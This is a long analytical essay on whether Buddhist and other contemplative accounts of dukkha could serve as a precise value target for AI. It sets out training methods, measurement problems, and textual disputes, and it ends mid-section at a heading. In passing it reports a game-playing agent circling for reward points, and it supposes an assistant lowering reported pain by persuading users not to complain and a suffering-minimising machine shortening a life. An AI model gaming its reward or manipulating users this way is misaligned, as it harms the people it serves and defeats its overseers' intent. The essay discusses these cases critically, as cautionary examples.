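# Can contemplative accounts of suffering specify a value target for AI?

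## What a value target needs and why suffering is proposed for one

Contemplative traditions are bodies of teaching and practice that train attention or prayer to change how people experience life. Buddhism is the best-known one built around suffering, which its teachers call dukkha in Pali (*duḥkha* in Sanskrit), a word usually translated as "suffering". The philosopher Calvin Baker explains in *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* that the tradition exists to overcome it. Since 2022 a handful of researchers have proposed applying such teachings to the design of artificial intelligence. The most ambitious version of the idea is to build AI systems that work to reduce suffering, using an account of suffering from people who have spent their lives studying it in themselves.

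A wise account of suffering can still be too imprecise to serve as a value target for AI. How precise it must be depends on how developers give an AI its goals.

### What a value target is

A value target is a statement of what designers want an AI system to bring about, precise enough to train or judge the system by. "Reduce suffering" is not yet precise enough to be one. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define the closely related term "alignment target" as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a quantity that training raises or lowers.

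Designers also have to define the target in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did nothing wrong by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later caused grave harm, someone judging by outcomes alone could still call the system misaligned. A developer who promises less suffering but decides afterwards which outcomes count has the same problem, because no result could show that the system had missed the target.

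Developers have three usual ways of giving a machine its target, and they often combine them. The oldest is a reward formula. In reinforcement learning, designers write a rule that gives a program a number, called the reward, for its actions, and the program learns by trial and error to make its total reward as large as it can. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program whose reward was its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

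Nobody knows how to write such a rule for good conversation, so developers learn one from people. Paid labellers compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these picks to predict a score for any answer, and the developers train the language model to give answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The target exists only as a pattern in the labellers' choices, which makes it hard to inspect, as Klingefjord and colleagues complain.

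The remaining way is a written document. In the original version, Constitutional AI, a language model uses a short list of principles to judge pairs of answers, and its judgments replace the labellers'. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its list with a longer text that explains its reasons. Claude generates training material from this text, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document, which the company trains its models to follow and tests them against.

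In principle, the choice of training method does not determine which values an AI is given. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) claims that a reward function can encode instructions, preferences or well-being with small changes, though it may be poorly suited to encoding norms. Gabriel is more cautious, arguing that reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum over time, fits moral theories that also maximise a sum, especially utilitarianism, much better than theories based on rights. Minimising suffering has the same mathematical structure, so it is easy to write as an objective, but this does not show that it is the right one.

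### Instructions, preferences and welfare

The options for what a value target should contain are usually divided using Gabriel's six categories: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. Three broad aims are enough here: following instructions, satisfying preferences, and promoting welfare. If a student asks an AI assistant for a plan to stay awake a third night before an exam, an assistant that aims to follow instructions writes the plan. One that aims to satisfy preferences considers what the student tends to choose, or would choose with better information, and may find that passing the exam matters more to the student than staying up. One that aims to promote welfare considers what is good for the student and probably recommends sleep.

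Each aim has known problems. Literal obedience can give people what they asked for but did not want, as when King Midas's food turned to gold. Serving preferences is also a problem when people want things that harm them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of people clicking on links that do them no good. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but misfortune may reconcile themselves to it and want less, in which case a system that served their preferences would leave them where they are.

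Welfare avoids these objections but faces others. Stealing may be in my interest even if I have no right to steal. Interests also conflict, so somebody has to decide how to trade them off, and whether animals and people not yet born count. Developers have been wary of handing such decisions to machines. OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because the company would then be deciding what is moral at a very broad level.

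Reducing suffering is a welfare aim, and a narrow one. That narrowness is a good part of its appeal.

### Why suffering

Anyone who wants an AI system to promote the good life has to choose among theories of it. Philosophers have argued for 2,500 years over whether it consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, developed virtues or a list of objective goods, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats this history as a foundation for work on flourishing. Suffering seems easier to agree on, because people who disagree about all of these theories still pull their hands out of a fire. Tutuncu (2025), in *The neuroscience of algorithmic suffering*, calls the capacity to suffer a trait common to humans everywhere. Suffering is also urgent in a way that a missing virtue is not, since someone with a kidney stone doesn't need to be persuaded that the pain should stop.

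Everyone has also experienced suffering directly, whereas justice has to be inferred from laws and outcomes. Contemplatives are relevant because they claim to have examined suffering longer and more carefully than anyone else. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, describe millennia of "inner" research into aligning human minds and think it reasonable to expect lessons for artificial ones. Academic theory has left room for contemplative accounts. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) notes that treatments of consciousness rarely address what suffering is, an omission that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called "a cognitive scotoma", or blind spot.

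These reasons are inconclusive so far. Everyone suffers, but people may mean different things by "suffering." Long study yields knowledge only if the method is sound, and millennia of study have not made astrology's method sound.

Most of the discussion centers on three proposals. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, propose the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for intelligent systems. Laukkonen and colleagues want to build in four contemplative principles, one of which, "boundless care", directs the system to reduce suffering universally. Hyvärinen (2022), in *Painful intelligence*, instead uses the theory of AI to explain human suffering, which would give a designer something closer to a formula.

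### Pain, unpleasantness, valence

A nurse who asks a patient to rate their pain from zero to ten is collecting a first-person report, which is a person's account of their own experience in words or ratings. The single number combines pain intensity, which is how strong the sensation is, with unpleasantness, which is how much it bothers the person. Researchers have people rate the two separately. A runner and a patient with an undiagnosed illness might report equally strong burning in the legs, but only the patient might find it hard to bear. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* uses a similar example, an athlete who puts up with pain in training for a later goal.

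People with pain asymbolia, a neurological condition, know where a pain is, how intense it is and whether it burns or freezes, but they do not suffer from it, according to *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020). Even if a sensor measured the strength of their pain signals perfectly, using it to estimate their suffering would give the wrong result whenever they were in pain.

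Valence is a broader notion than suffering. It is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A warm bath has positive valence, while embarrassment has negative valence even though it involves no pain. Biologically minded writers use the word a little differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), for example, defines valence as the distinction between states that are good or bad for an organism's survival. The two meanings usually agree, but an undetected tumour is very bad for survival and may feel like nothing.

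*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* follows Metzinger in holding that suffering requires a loss of control as well as negative valence. Baker, describing the Buddhist view, locates the badness in aversion, the wish for an experience to go away. Minimising suffering could therefore mean minimising negative valence, negative valence combined with a loss of control, or aversion, and these do not always occur at the same moments.

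A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Exam marks are a decent proxy for learning until a school teaches only how to pass the exam.

### Five requirements

For suffering to serve as a quantity that an AI system minimises, five things have to hold.

The target must specify what counts as suffering. Baker gives the example of a blood test, where the needle is unpleasant for everyone, but some people watch with fascination while others are sick with worry. On the Buddhist analysis, the fascinated patient does not suffer. A target based on negative valence would call for numbing cream for both patients, whereas one based on aversion would call only for treating the worried patient's fear. Designers have to choose between these before training because the choice defines the training objective.

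Someone must also be able to detect suffering in a particular individual at a particular time. The obvious way is to ask the person. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests that a user might report how much a headache hurts, and that an assistant could learn from those reports to recommend better medication. That may work well for headaches, but infants and animals can't report their suffering. And if suffering lies in aversion rather than in pain, the user has to notice and rate something much subtler than a headache.

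A value target needs a scale with a zero point, which is the requirement people most easily overlook. Suppose a system must choose between two futures. In one, ten people each suffer at level 2; in the other, four people each suffer at level 4. The totals are 20 and 16, so a system that minimises total suffering picks the future with four people. Now suppose the scale started in the wrong place, and what people called level 1 was really no suffering. Every level drops by one, the totals become 10 and 12, and the system picks the future with ten people. The choice changes even though everyone's experience, and the order in which they rank their own states, stays the same. The position of zero can decide the answer whenever a choice affects how many individuals exist or how many the system counts.

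Comparing or adding suffering across people raises a separate difficulty, because one person's units may not be the same size as another's. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives the standard utilitarian formula. If people of type i make up a share pᵢ of the population and can expect a benefit uᵢ, total welfare is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …. For suffering, one would minimise the corresponding sum. Suppose one treatment takes Ana from 6 to 4, another takes Ben from 6 to 3, and there is money for only one. The sum favours Ben, but if each of Ana's points is worth two of Ben's, it favours Ana, and we can't tell from their reports whether it is. The same paper defines a less demanding standard, "uplift", which requires only that every type of person end up better off than without the machine. Uplift can be assessed without comparing Ana's points with Ben's, but it gives no guidance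 when helping one means not helping the other.

A system that runs on a single reward number has to compare all outcomes. Such a number can express every goal only under certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out to specify in full. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out one consequence, that a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability. Any two outcomes must be rankable, and any two goods must trade against each other at some rate. Some Buddhist writing does lean towards adding up suffering across beings. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva held that a compassionate person must bring about one being's suffering if it ends the suffering of many. Baker considers this only suggestive evidence of aggregation, since Buddhist philosophers were not trying to develop systematic ethical theories. A written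 document does not need such complete comparisons. For example, it can include an instruction to be gentle with frightened people without specifying how many frightened people equal one in agony.

Finally, the target has to hold up under strong optimisation. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for when a system optimises it hard enough. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved performance by a more trusted standard and then made it worse. The headache assistant could lower reported pain by providing better medicine, but also by persuading the user that it is rude to complain, a method that a weak system may never find.

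### Agreement in words, in structure and in verdicts

Contemplative accounts would be a stronger basis for a value target if traditions that developed separately had reached the same conclusions. Laukkonen and colleagues draw mainly on modern Buddhist practice and expect other traditions to add to it later, which assumes these additions will be compatible with it. However, saying that the traditions agree can mean at least three things.

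Agreement in words is the easiest kind to reach. Teachers use similar terms, such as attachment, surrender or peace, and their translators may have chosen those terms for them. Anthropic found this kind of agreement when it gathered principles for its models from the public. One statement with broad support was that the AI should always do the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues quote it to show how little such support settles. People who disagree about what is right can all endorse it, and a model trained on it doesn't learn how to handle a hard request.

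Agreement in structure goes deeper, because the teachers name similar causes of suffering. They hold, for instance, that pain becomes suffering when a person fights it, which is a testable claim about how minds work. But two teachers could both accept this claim and still disagree about a widow who has grieved for years and would not give up her grief if she could. One might see clinging, and therefore suffering that a kind helper would ease, while the other might think that she is not fighting anything and that her grief is a form of love.

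Agreement in verdicts means agreeing on which cases are suffering and which are not. A value target needs this kind of agreement because training relies on verdicts. A labeller gives a verdict with each choice between two answers, and a reward formula gives one for every situation it is applied to. A model that applies a written document to a real conversation also has to reach a verdict, and where the text leaves the matter open, the model fills the gap by itself. OpenAI makes the same point about "helpful and safe", whose meaning depends on context and on contested value judgments, so its document includes worked examples near the difficult boundaries.

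A designer could skip the search for agreement and adopt the verdicts of a single school. That would yield a definite target, but it would give up the claim to universality that made suffering attractive. It would also conflict with the demand of Klingefjord and colleagues that the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. A search for agreement is more likely to find that the schools agree in part. Nearly everyone will call an untreated burn suffering, and a system confined to cases like that might do a lot of good. But a strong optimiser does not stay among the cases its designers had in mind, so the target would also have to give verdicts on the widow, the fascinated patient and the man who has learned to want nothing.

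## What Buddhist texts mean by dukkha

A designer who adopted only Buddhism's judgments would still have to choose among several meanings of its central term, dukkha. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the prefix *su-* means good or easy and *du-* means bad or difficult, so in the plainest sense *sukha* means pleasant and dukkha means unpleasant. Buddhist teachers extended the word well beyond this, and in its widest use it applies to everything that depends on causes, including a good dinner and a stone.

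Most of the early passages on dukkha discussed here come from the Saṁyutta Nikāya, a collection of Pali discourses that Buddhists attribute to the Buddha and his disciples. Later Buddhist writers disagreed about what those passages imply, and some of their disagreements affect what a machine would have to measure.

### Painful feeling and the first noble truth

In its narrowest use, dukkha is one of the three feeling tones (*vedanā*). Every experience is pleasant, painful or neither, and dukkha is the painful kind, whether physical or mental. A stubbed toe and the sadness after a bad phone call both count for as long as they hurt. In the notes to his Access to Insight translation of the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, which Buddhists regard as the Buddha's first discourse, Peter Harvey explains that the noun mainly means physical pain but extends to unhappiness. This use comes close to negative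 valence.

In the first discourse the Buddha applies the word much more broadly. His list, which is the first noble truth, begins with birth, ageing, illness and death, followed by sorrow, lamentation, physical pain, unhappiness and distress. It then includes being joined to what one dislikes, being parted from what one likes and not getting what one wants. It ends with what Harvey calls the "bundles of grasping-fuel": the body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness, which people generally take to be "I".

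The list mixes feelings, such as sorrow, with events, such as birth, and with the ingredients of a person. Harvey explains that dukkha is an adjective in the phrase usually translated "birth is suffering", so the Buddha is saying that birth is painful because it brings pain, not that it is a form of suffering. The last item covers a whole person at every moment, whatever their mood.

In a passage from *The First Noble Truth*, an anthology of discourses, the Buddha explains "not getting what one wants" using the example of people who are subject to birth, ageing and death and wish they were not. Wishing cannot achieve this, so an assistant that satisfied every preference it could would still not relieve this kind of dukkha.

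### Pain, change and conditioned existence

In Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, a questioner asks Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, what dukkha is. Sāriputta answers that there are three kinds, due to pain, change and "formations". A translator's note gives the traditional explanation of each. The dukkha of pain is painful feeling, bodily or mental. The dukkha of change is pleasant feeling, because it brings suffering when it ends. The dukkha of formations, or conditioned existence, is every phenomenon that depends on causes, because all such phenomena arise and pass away.

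The Indian philosopher Vasubandhu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* places in the fourth to fifth century, pairs the three kinds of dukkha with the feeling tones in the *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, his long commentary on early Buddhist doctrine. Disagreeable things are dukkha in themselves, agreeable things because they change, and neutral things because they are conditioned. He adds that being conditioned makes all of them dukkha. A toothache is therefore dukkha both as pain and as something conditioned. A slice of cake is dukkha because it changes and because it is conditioned, and staring at a wall is dukkha only because it is conditioned.

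Vasubandhu accepts that eating cake is pleasant. He quotes a discourse in which pleasant feeling is agreeable when it arises and while it lasts, and is suffering only in its change. Someone who wanted to measure the dukkha of change would have to decide whether to record it during the eating, when nothing hurts, or afterwards, when the person may feel disappointed or may just be full.

In Vasubandhu's account, most people never notice conditioned dukkha. He cites a comparison with a hair, which nobody feels on the palm but which causes pain and injury in the eye. Ordinary people are like the palm, while the *āryas*, those whom insight has made spiritually noble, are like the eye. He writes that existence in the highest heaven seems more painful to the *āryas* than the worst hell seems to fools.

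Buddhists also treat dukkha as a mark of conditioned things, which they contemplate alongside the impermanence of those things and their lack of a self. The mark covers roughly the same things as conditioned dukkha, but it is a property that a meditator learns to see in them, and it can be present even when nobody feels bad. Buddhist writers disagree about which things have it. In *Craving and dukkha*, Bhikkhu Anālayo (2019) applies it to all conditioned phenomena, whereas Vasubandhu restricts it to "impure" ones, which excludes the path to awakening.

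### The two darts

The best-known Buddhist account of how pain turns into suffering uses a comparison with two darts. In the *Sallatha Sutta* (translated by Nyanaponika Thera, on Access to Insight), the Buddha says that trained and untrained people both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings, then asks how the two groups differ.

When an untrained person feels bodily pain, they worry, grieve, weep and beat their breast. They then have two painful feelings, one bodily and one mental, like a man hit by one dart and then by a second. A trained person feels only the bodily pain.

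The Buddha also describes what follows the second dart. The untrained person resists the pain and develops a lasting tendency to resist it. Knowing no other escape from pain, the person turns to sensual pleasure and develops a tendency to lust after pleasant feelings. Because the person does not understand how feelings arise and end, a tendency to ignorance about neutral feelings develops too. So the second dart adds pain at the time, and each episode also makes the next reaction more likely.

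In the discourse, the Buddha distinguishes an unpleasant feeling, the first dart, from the distress that a person adds to it, the second. The darts don't quite correspond to pain intensity and unpleasantness, which researchers rate separately, because the trained person still has a *painful* feeling, and that feeling tone is already a kind of unpleasantness. A single rating of how much a pain bothers someone could easily mix the unpleasant feeling with the added distress.

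The comparison also starts from bodily pain, which makes it awkward to apply to loss. A widow has no bodily wound, and she mourns by grieving and weeping, which the Buddha assigns to the second dart. If a designer extended the discourse to bereavement, all of her grief would count as the second dart. This would give a value target the definite answer it needs about bereavement, but a widow who would not give up her grief has no reason to accept it.

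### From feeling to craving to dukkha

The reaction that the second dart represents comes from craving. Buddhists place craving in a sequence called dependent arising, in which each condition gives rise to the next. Ignorance is at the root. As long as it lasts, feelings trigger craving, and craving leads to further birth, ageing and death, and so to dukkha.

Craving here translates *taṇhā*, which is narrower than wanting. Harvey glosses it as "demanding desire" and contrasts it with *chanda*, the desire to do something, which can be a wholesome part of the path. A nurse can want to get better at inserting needles without craving anything. In the first discourse, the Buddha names three objects of craving: sense pleasures, existence, and the extermination of what one does not like.

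Some modern writers reverse the order and treat craving as a response to dukkha. Anālayo attributes this view to the scholar John Peacock, probably influenced by the Buddhist writer Stephen Batchelor, and rejects it under two meanings of dukkha. If dukkha means painful feeling, the view is partly right, since untrained people do crave relief from pain, but it leaves out the craving that pleasant and neutral feelings set off. If dukkha means conditioned existence, the view could be that any experience might lead to craving, which everyone already accepts, or that every experience must. In the second case nobody could end craving while alive, but the early texts hold that the Buddha and his awakened disciples did.

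Anālayo illustrates the usual order with King Pasenadi, who ate too much and came to the Buddha in physical discomfort. The king craved food he liked, and the dukkha came afterwards. The Buddha taught him to eat mindfully, and he lost weight. A system that monitored only pain would have detected the discomfort but not the enjoyable meals that caused it.

The first discourse also assigns a task to each of the four truths. People are to fully understand dukkha, abandon craving, experience the cessation of dukkha for themselves and develop the path. Reducing dukkha is not one of these tasks. Anālayo points to another discourse in which dukkha is the immediate condition for faith, which leads to gladness, calm, concentration and finally liberation. Following an instruction to reduce dukkha wherever it appears could remove what moves people to start on the path.

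### The case against "suffering"

Anālayo calls "suffering," the standard translation of dukkha, misleading. He thinks it is wrong for the feeling tone because pain need not lead to suffering, as the two darts show. He thinks it is also wrong for conditioned things, because these include pleasant experiences. The fact that pleasant experiences change does not make them suffering, because painful experiences change too, and people are glad when they do. For Anālayo, suffering is a reaction of an untrained mind, so it makes no sense to attribute it to all conditioned phenomena. He would leave the word in Pali, or use "painful" or "unpleasant" for the feeling tone and "unsatisfactory" for conditioned things.

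Among other translators who have moved away from "suffering", Harvey uses "pain" and "painful", and Thanissaro Bhikkhu uses "stress" and "stressful" in his version of the first discourse on Access to Insight. But Bhikkhu Sujato keeps "suffering" in Dhamma.gift's *Dukkhatāsutta*, where he translates the three kinds as suffering inherent in painful feeling, in conditions and in perishing. Maurice Walshe also keeps it in his translation of the same discourse for Access to Insight, and explains in a note that he means it in the most general sense. Both use a qualifying phrase to make the distinctions that Anālayo makes with separate English words.

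Either policy works for reading scripture, but Anālayo's is better for designing a measurement because he gives different things different names. However, his "unsatisfactory" seems too mild for some later authors. Vasubandhu, for example, describes āryas as tormented by dukkha, as if by a hair in the eye.

That image also seems to conflict with the two darts, where training removes distress rather than revealing more of it. Some meditation manuals likewise describe stages of insight that bring fear and misery. The two passages may be compatible, because "noble" in Harvey's notes covers everyone from the first breakthrough onwards, so the people in torment may not have finished the path. Even so, a meditator could report less dukkha in one sense of the word and more in another.

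### Whether pleasure is only relief

Vasubandhu also addressed Buddhists who went further and denied that pleasure exists. The most persuasive reason he records is that what people call pleasure is pain lessening, since they feel it only after something has tormented them. For example, they enjoy food after being hungry and a fire after being cold.

*Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)* (Hanner, 2021) describes Vasubandhu's work of that name as both an exposition and a record of the major doctrinal disputes of its time, so an argument's presence in it does not show that Vasubandhu accepted it. The explanation of the three kinds of dukkha conflicts with the view that no feelings are agreeable, because the dukkha of change applies only to feelings that are agreeable while they last. Vasubandhu also reports the explanation that the noble truths include suffering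 and not happiness because happiness exists but is slight.

The early discourses are also hard to reconcile with the view that happiness is only a reduction in pain. In passages collected on Dhamma.gift, the Buddha ranks mental happiness above physical happiness, and happiness free of rapture above happiness with it. Someone who held that view could perhaps reinterpret these rankings as comparing larger and smaller reductions in pain, but nothing in the wording suggests this.

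The argument from relief is weak in any case. It fits food and warmth well, but it fits a joke or an unexpected view of the sea badly unless one assumes an unnoticed craving for them. The dispute matters for a value target because, if those who deny pleasure were right, the target would not need to include pleasure separately. A system that minimised pain would automatically promote pleasure.

### Whether an awakened person still feels pain

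In the dialogue *The Questions of King Milinda*, a king whom scholars identify with the Greek ruler Menander puts this problem directly to a monk, Nāgasena. Access to Insight's *Milindapañha* says an unknown author composed the work around the beginning of the Common Era. It has great authority in all Theravādin countries, where Buddhists follow the Pali texts, but only some of them treat it as scripture.

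In *The Questions of King Milinda* (Buddhist Publication Society), the king asks whether someone who will not be reborn still has painful feelings. Nāgasena replies that such a person, an *arahat*, feels bodily pain but not mental pain, because awakening removes only the cause of mental pain. According to a note to the translation, aversion causes mental pain, while bodily pain comes from the body itself, which an arahat still has.

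Nāgasena returns to the point later in Rhys Davids's translation, *Questions of King Milinda Part 02*. He says that arahats have no command over fatigue, disease or old age, just as creatures that live on the land have no command over the land. He compares an ordinary person in pain to a starving ox tied with a thin rope of grass. If the ox becomes excited, it breaks loose and drags the rope along. In the same way, pain excites an untrained mind, which then throws the body about. In a passage available on JainQQ, Nāgasena also denies that all pain comes from karma, the effect of past deeds, and lists eight causes of suffering that include the bodily humours and changes in temperature. On this account, ending craving would still leave pain that needs medical treatment.

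The king asks why arahats do not hasten their deaths if life still brings them pain. Nāgasena answers that they feel neither approval nor repugnance, and compares them to people who wait for fruit to ripen instead of picking it unripe. He quotes Sāriputta, who delights in neither dying nor living and waits for his time as a hired man waits for his wages. On this account, an arahat can be in pain without asking anyone to end it.

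The effect of awakening on pleasure is less clear. In the prose of the two-darts discourse, the trained person feels pleasant, painful and neutral feelings like everyone else. But in the closing verses, in Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36.6 Sallasutta*, the wise do not feel "the pleasant and painful mental feeling". Taken literally, this means they have lost mental pleasure along with mental pain. The next lines are about not being provoked by desirable things, so the poet may have meant only the pleasure of getting what one craves.

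### Emptiness and the diagnosis

Mahāyāna Buddhism, a later movement, placed more weight on emptiness, the teaching that nothing has a fixed nature of its own. Śāntideva applies this to feelings in *The Way of the Bodhisattva*, which the Tsadra Foundation presents verse by verse. He argues that if pain were real by its own nature, joy could not displace it, and that if pleasure were, delicious food would please even someone in agony.

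He then rejects the idea that pain persists during joy in a subtle form, which the person experiences as mere pleasure. He argues, in a verse on another Tsadra Foundation page, that subtle pain would still be pain, and a joyful person isn't in pain. A Tibetan commentary, also from the Tsadra Foundation, concludes that a feeling of suffering that "exists in reality" is a product of deluded, conceptual thought.

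In the early discourses, people suffer because they crave some feelings and resist others, and ignorance lies behind the craving. For Śāntideva, this ignorance includes taking the feelings themselves to be solid things, worth chasing or fleeing. Ending suffering therefore requires recognizing that feelings are not solid, as well as no longer reacting to them. Pain still hurts on this view. Mahāyāna philosophers generally distinguish how things appear in daily life from how they ultimately are, and pain clearly belongs to daily life. But they would object to the idea that suffering has a true size, independent of how a mind constructs it, that an instrument could measure.

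### Valence as temperature

A modern interpretation measures suffering on a scale like temperature, with an absolute zero. *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses this explanation by the online writer lsusr, which Alexander distinguishes from the orthodox answer. Physically there is only heat, though people naively think of hot and cold as two things with a neutral point between them. Even at −50°F, the temperature is still 228 kelvin, far above absolute zero.

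On this view, suffering works like heat. Joy is a lower amount of suffering, though people usually think of the two as opposites on either side of "okay". Zero is nirvana, the end of craving, which would feel better than any pleasure. "Life is suffering" would then be literally true, because every state short of nirvana involves some suffering, just as every temperature above absolute zero involves some heat. Alexander finds the model useful for understanding what Buddhists are asserting, whether or not it is right.

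In a verse on Access to Insight, the wise person knows pleasant, painful and neutral feelings "all as ill". In a passage on JainQQ, Nāgasena tells the king that nirvana is all bliss with no pain mixed in, and that any hardship belongs to the search for it. His description counts against the picture of nirvana as a featureless, neutral state, though whether the absence of suffering is good or merely neutral remains in dispute.

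The model does worse on pleasure. It implies that joy is a small amount of suffering, which is close to the argument from relief that Vasubandhu records and to the subtle pain that Śāntideva rejects. It also implies that happier states contain less conditioned dukkha. Vasubandhu, however, describes all of existence as having "the same flavor" of conditioned suffering. Heaven and hell are both conditioned, even though they feel very different.

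The texts also don't treat neutral feeling as an illusion. It is one of the three feeling tones, and Vasubandhu offers a way to identify it. The scholar Kramer explains that, in another work, Vasubandhu defines pleasant feeling as the kind one wishes to be reunited with once it has stopped, unpleasant feeling as the kind one wishes to be parted from, and neutral feeling as the kind that prompts neither wish. A psychologist could turn this into a questionnaire, but the definition is hard to apply to arahats. If they no longer wish their pain away, the definition would classify their toothaches as neutral, while Nāgasena insists that they are painful. One could reply that a mild wish to be rid of pain can survive without craving, but then the questionnaire would have to distinguish that wish from craving.

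Putting zero at nirvana would make contented people count as suffering. If nirvana involves 10 fewer units of suffering than what people call neutral, someone 3 units better than neutral still has 7 units of suffering, and a hundred such people have 700. Ten people who are each 4 units worse than neutral have a total of only 140, so a system that minimised the total would choose the world with the ten unhappy people. People who have not reached nirvana could not check this scale from their own experience.

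### What a machine would count

Suppose Ruth has a toothache for an hour and spends the second half of it dreading the loss of the tooth. She then reads for two hours, feeling little pleasure or pain. After that she has dinner with a friend for an hour, and for the last half-hour she keeps wishing the evening would not end. A machine with perfect access to her experience and an instruction to reduce dukkha could count the dukkha in these four hours in several ways.

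| What the machine counts as dukkha | Hours counted | What would lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| Painful feeling | 1 | Treating the tooth |
| The second dart | ½ | Calming the dread, with or without treating the tooth |
| Craving and aversion | 1 | Calming the dread and the wish to prolong dinner |
| Pain and change | 2 | Treating the tooth, or replacing dinner with more reading |
| Conditioned existence | 4 | Only fewer hours of experience |

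Painful feeling and craving each total one hour, but they overlap for only half an hour. A developer who compared the totals would see no difference between two machines that were about to act differently. If Ruth were an arahat, she would have no second dart and no craving, but her toothache would still last an hour.

The first noble truth is harder to turn into a table row. A machine searching for instances of each kind of suffering on its list would find an illness, a parting from a friend, and ageing, which Ruth was doing throughout. The final item, the bundles that make up a person, would again bring the count to four hours, because they were present the whole time.

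If the machine counts conditioned existence as dukkha, it has a reason to shorten Ruth's life. No Buddhist teacher quoted here would accept that. The Buddha lists the craving for extermination among the causes of dukkha, and Nāgasena's arahats wait for death without hurrying it. These restraints come from the wider teaching on dukkha, so a machine given only an amount of dukkha to reduce would lack them.

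## How other contemplative traditions define and value suffering

A designer who found the uses of dukkha too varied might look for what other traditions have in common. Hindu and Jain teachers, Greek philosophers, and Christian and Muslim mystics all tried to explain what suffering is and how it ends. They disagreed most about whether some suffering is worth having.

Three imaginary people make the accounts easier to compare. An adept with a kidney stone is in severe pain but feels no aversion to it. A contented person goes from one pleasure to the next without pain or worry. A mystic longs for God so much that it hurts, but would refuse a pill that took the longing away.

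### Sāṃkhya and Yoga

Sāṃkhya, one of the oldest schools of Hindu philosophy, starts from suffering. *The Sāmkhya Kārikā* (Īśvara Kṛṣṇa and Gaudapādācārya), the school's classic poem with an early commentary, opens with a "threefold misery" and the question of how to remove it. JainQQ's *Samayasara* explains that the three kinds differ by source. Some suffering comes from one's own body, as in disease, or mind. Some comes from the surroundings, as in a snakebite, and some from supernatural influences.

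People already have ordinary remedies for much of this, but Īśvara Kṛṣṇa objects that none is certain or final. A doctor may fail to cure a fever, or the fever may return. In the next verse (translated in Ishvarakrishna and Iyer's *The Sankhya Karika*), he also criticizes the remedies of scripture, which commentators take to mean rituals such as animal sacrifice. He recommends knowledge instead.

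A person needs to know the difference between Self and Nature. In Īśvarakṛṣṇa's *Verses on Enumeration*, a modern translation of the same poem, each living being has or is a Self, which is pure inactive consciousness. Everything else, including the mind and its moods, belongs to Nature. Experience arises when a Self is in "conjunction" with Nature. A person who learns to tell them apart reaches liberation, which is the Self's "aloneness".

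Kenney, in *The Concept of Suffering in Classical Samkhya*, notes that the word for suffering occurs only twice in the *Samkhyakarika*. In the later verse, the Self attains suffering, which is puzzling if the Self never acts or changes. If only the mind suffers, the Self needs no rescue, but if the Self suffers, it is not the pure witness that the school describes. Later commentators compared the Self to a clear crystal that looks red beside a red flower. Someone who wanted to measure suffering would still have to decide whether the Self's apparent suffering counts.

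Patañjali adopted much of this picture in the *Yoga Sūtra*, a manual of practice from the early centuries CE. The Yoga Institute's *Patanjali Yoga Sutra 2.15* translates verse II.15 as "to the discriminating all is nothing but pain". Patañjali gives four reasons: pleasures change, anxiety accompanies them, they leave impressions in the mind, and the "qualities" that make up Nature work against one another. Swami Krishnananda, a modern teacher, explains the anxiety as the worry, during a pleasure, that it is about to end. Other translators soften the verse, as in HereNow4U's *Patanjali Yoga Sutras* (2015), where everything is only "as it were, painful".

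Yoga Sutra 2.15 says that everything is pain to the clear-sighted, but most people do not see this pain. According to a commentary in TLAYT's *Yoga Sutra 2.15 to the clear-sighted everything is pain alone*, people without clear sight recognise only the pain they are in, and do not realise that it will produce more. An older commentary compares the discerning person to an eyeball, which can be hurt by a thread of wool that the rest of the body would hardly feel.

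Vasubandhu used nearly the same image, a hair in the eye, for conditioned dukkha. Patañjali's "change" and "impressions" also echo the Sanskrit names of two Buddhist kinds of dukkha. But the match is partly just in the wording, because Patañjali uses *saṃskāra* to mean a trace in the mind, while the Buddhists use it to mean anything that depends on causes. These schools also read and argued with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that each discovered it independently.

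In verse II.16 Patañjali limits the task to avoiding pain that has not yet come. The commentary in Patañjali's *Yoga-sutra with Bhasya* explains that past pain is over and present pain is already being felt, so it is too late to avoid either. In II.17 he identifies the cause of future pain as the conjunction of the seer with what is seen. For an adept with a kidney stone, the pain still to come includes the next hour's, which a doctor could shorten, and that of future lives, which only discernment could prevent.

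### Advaita Vedānta and Jain austerity

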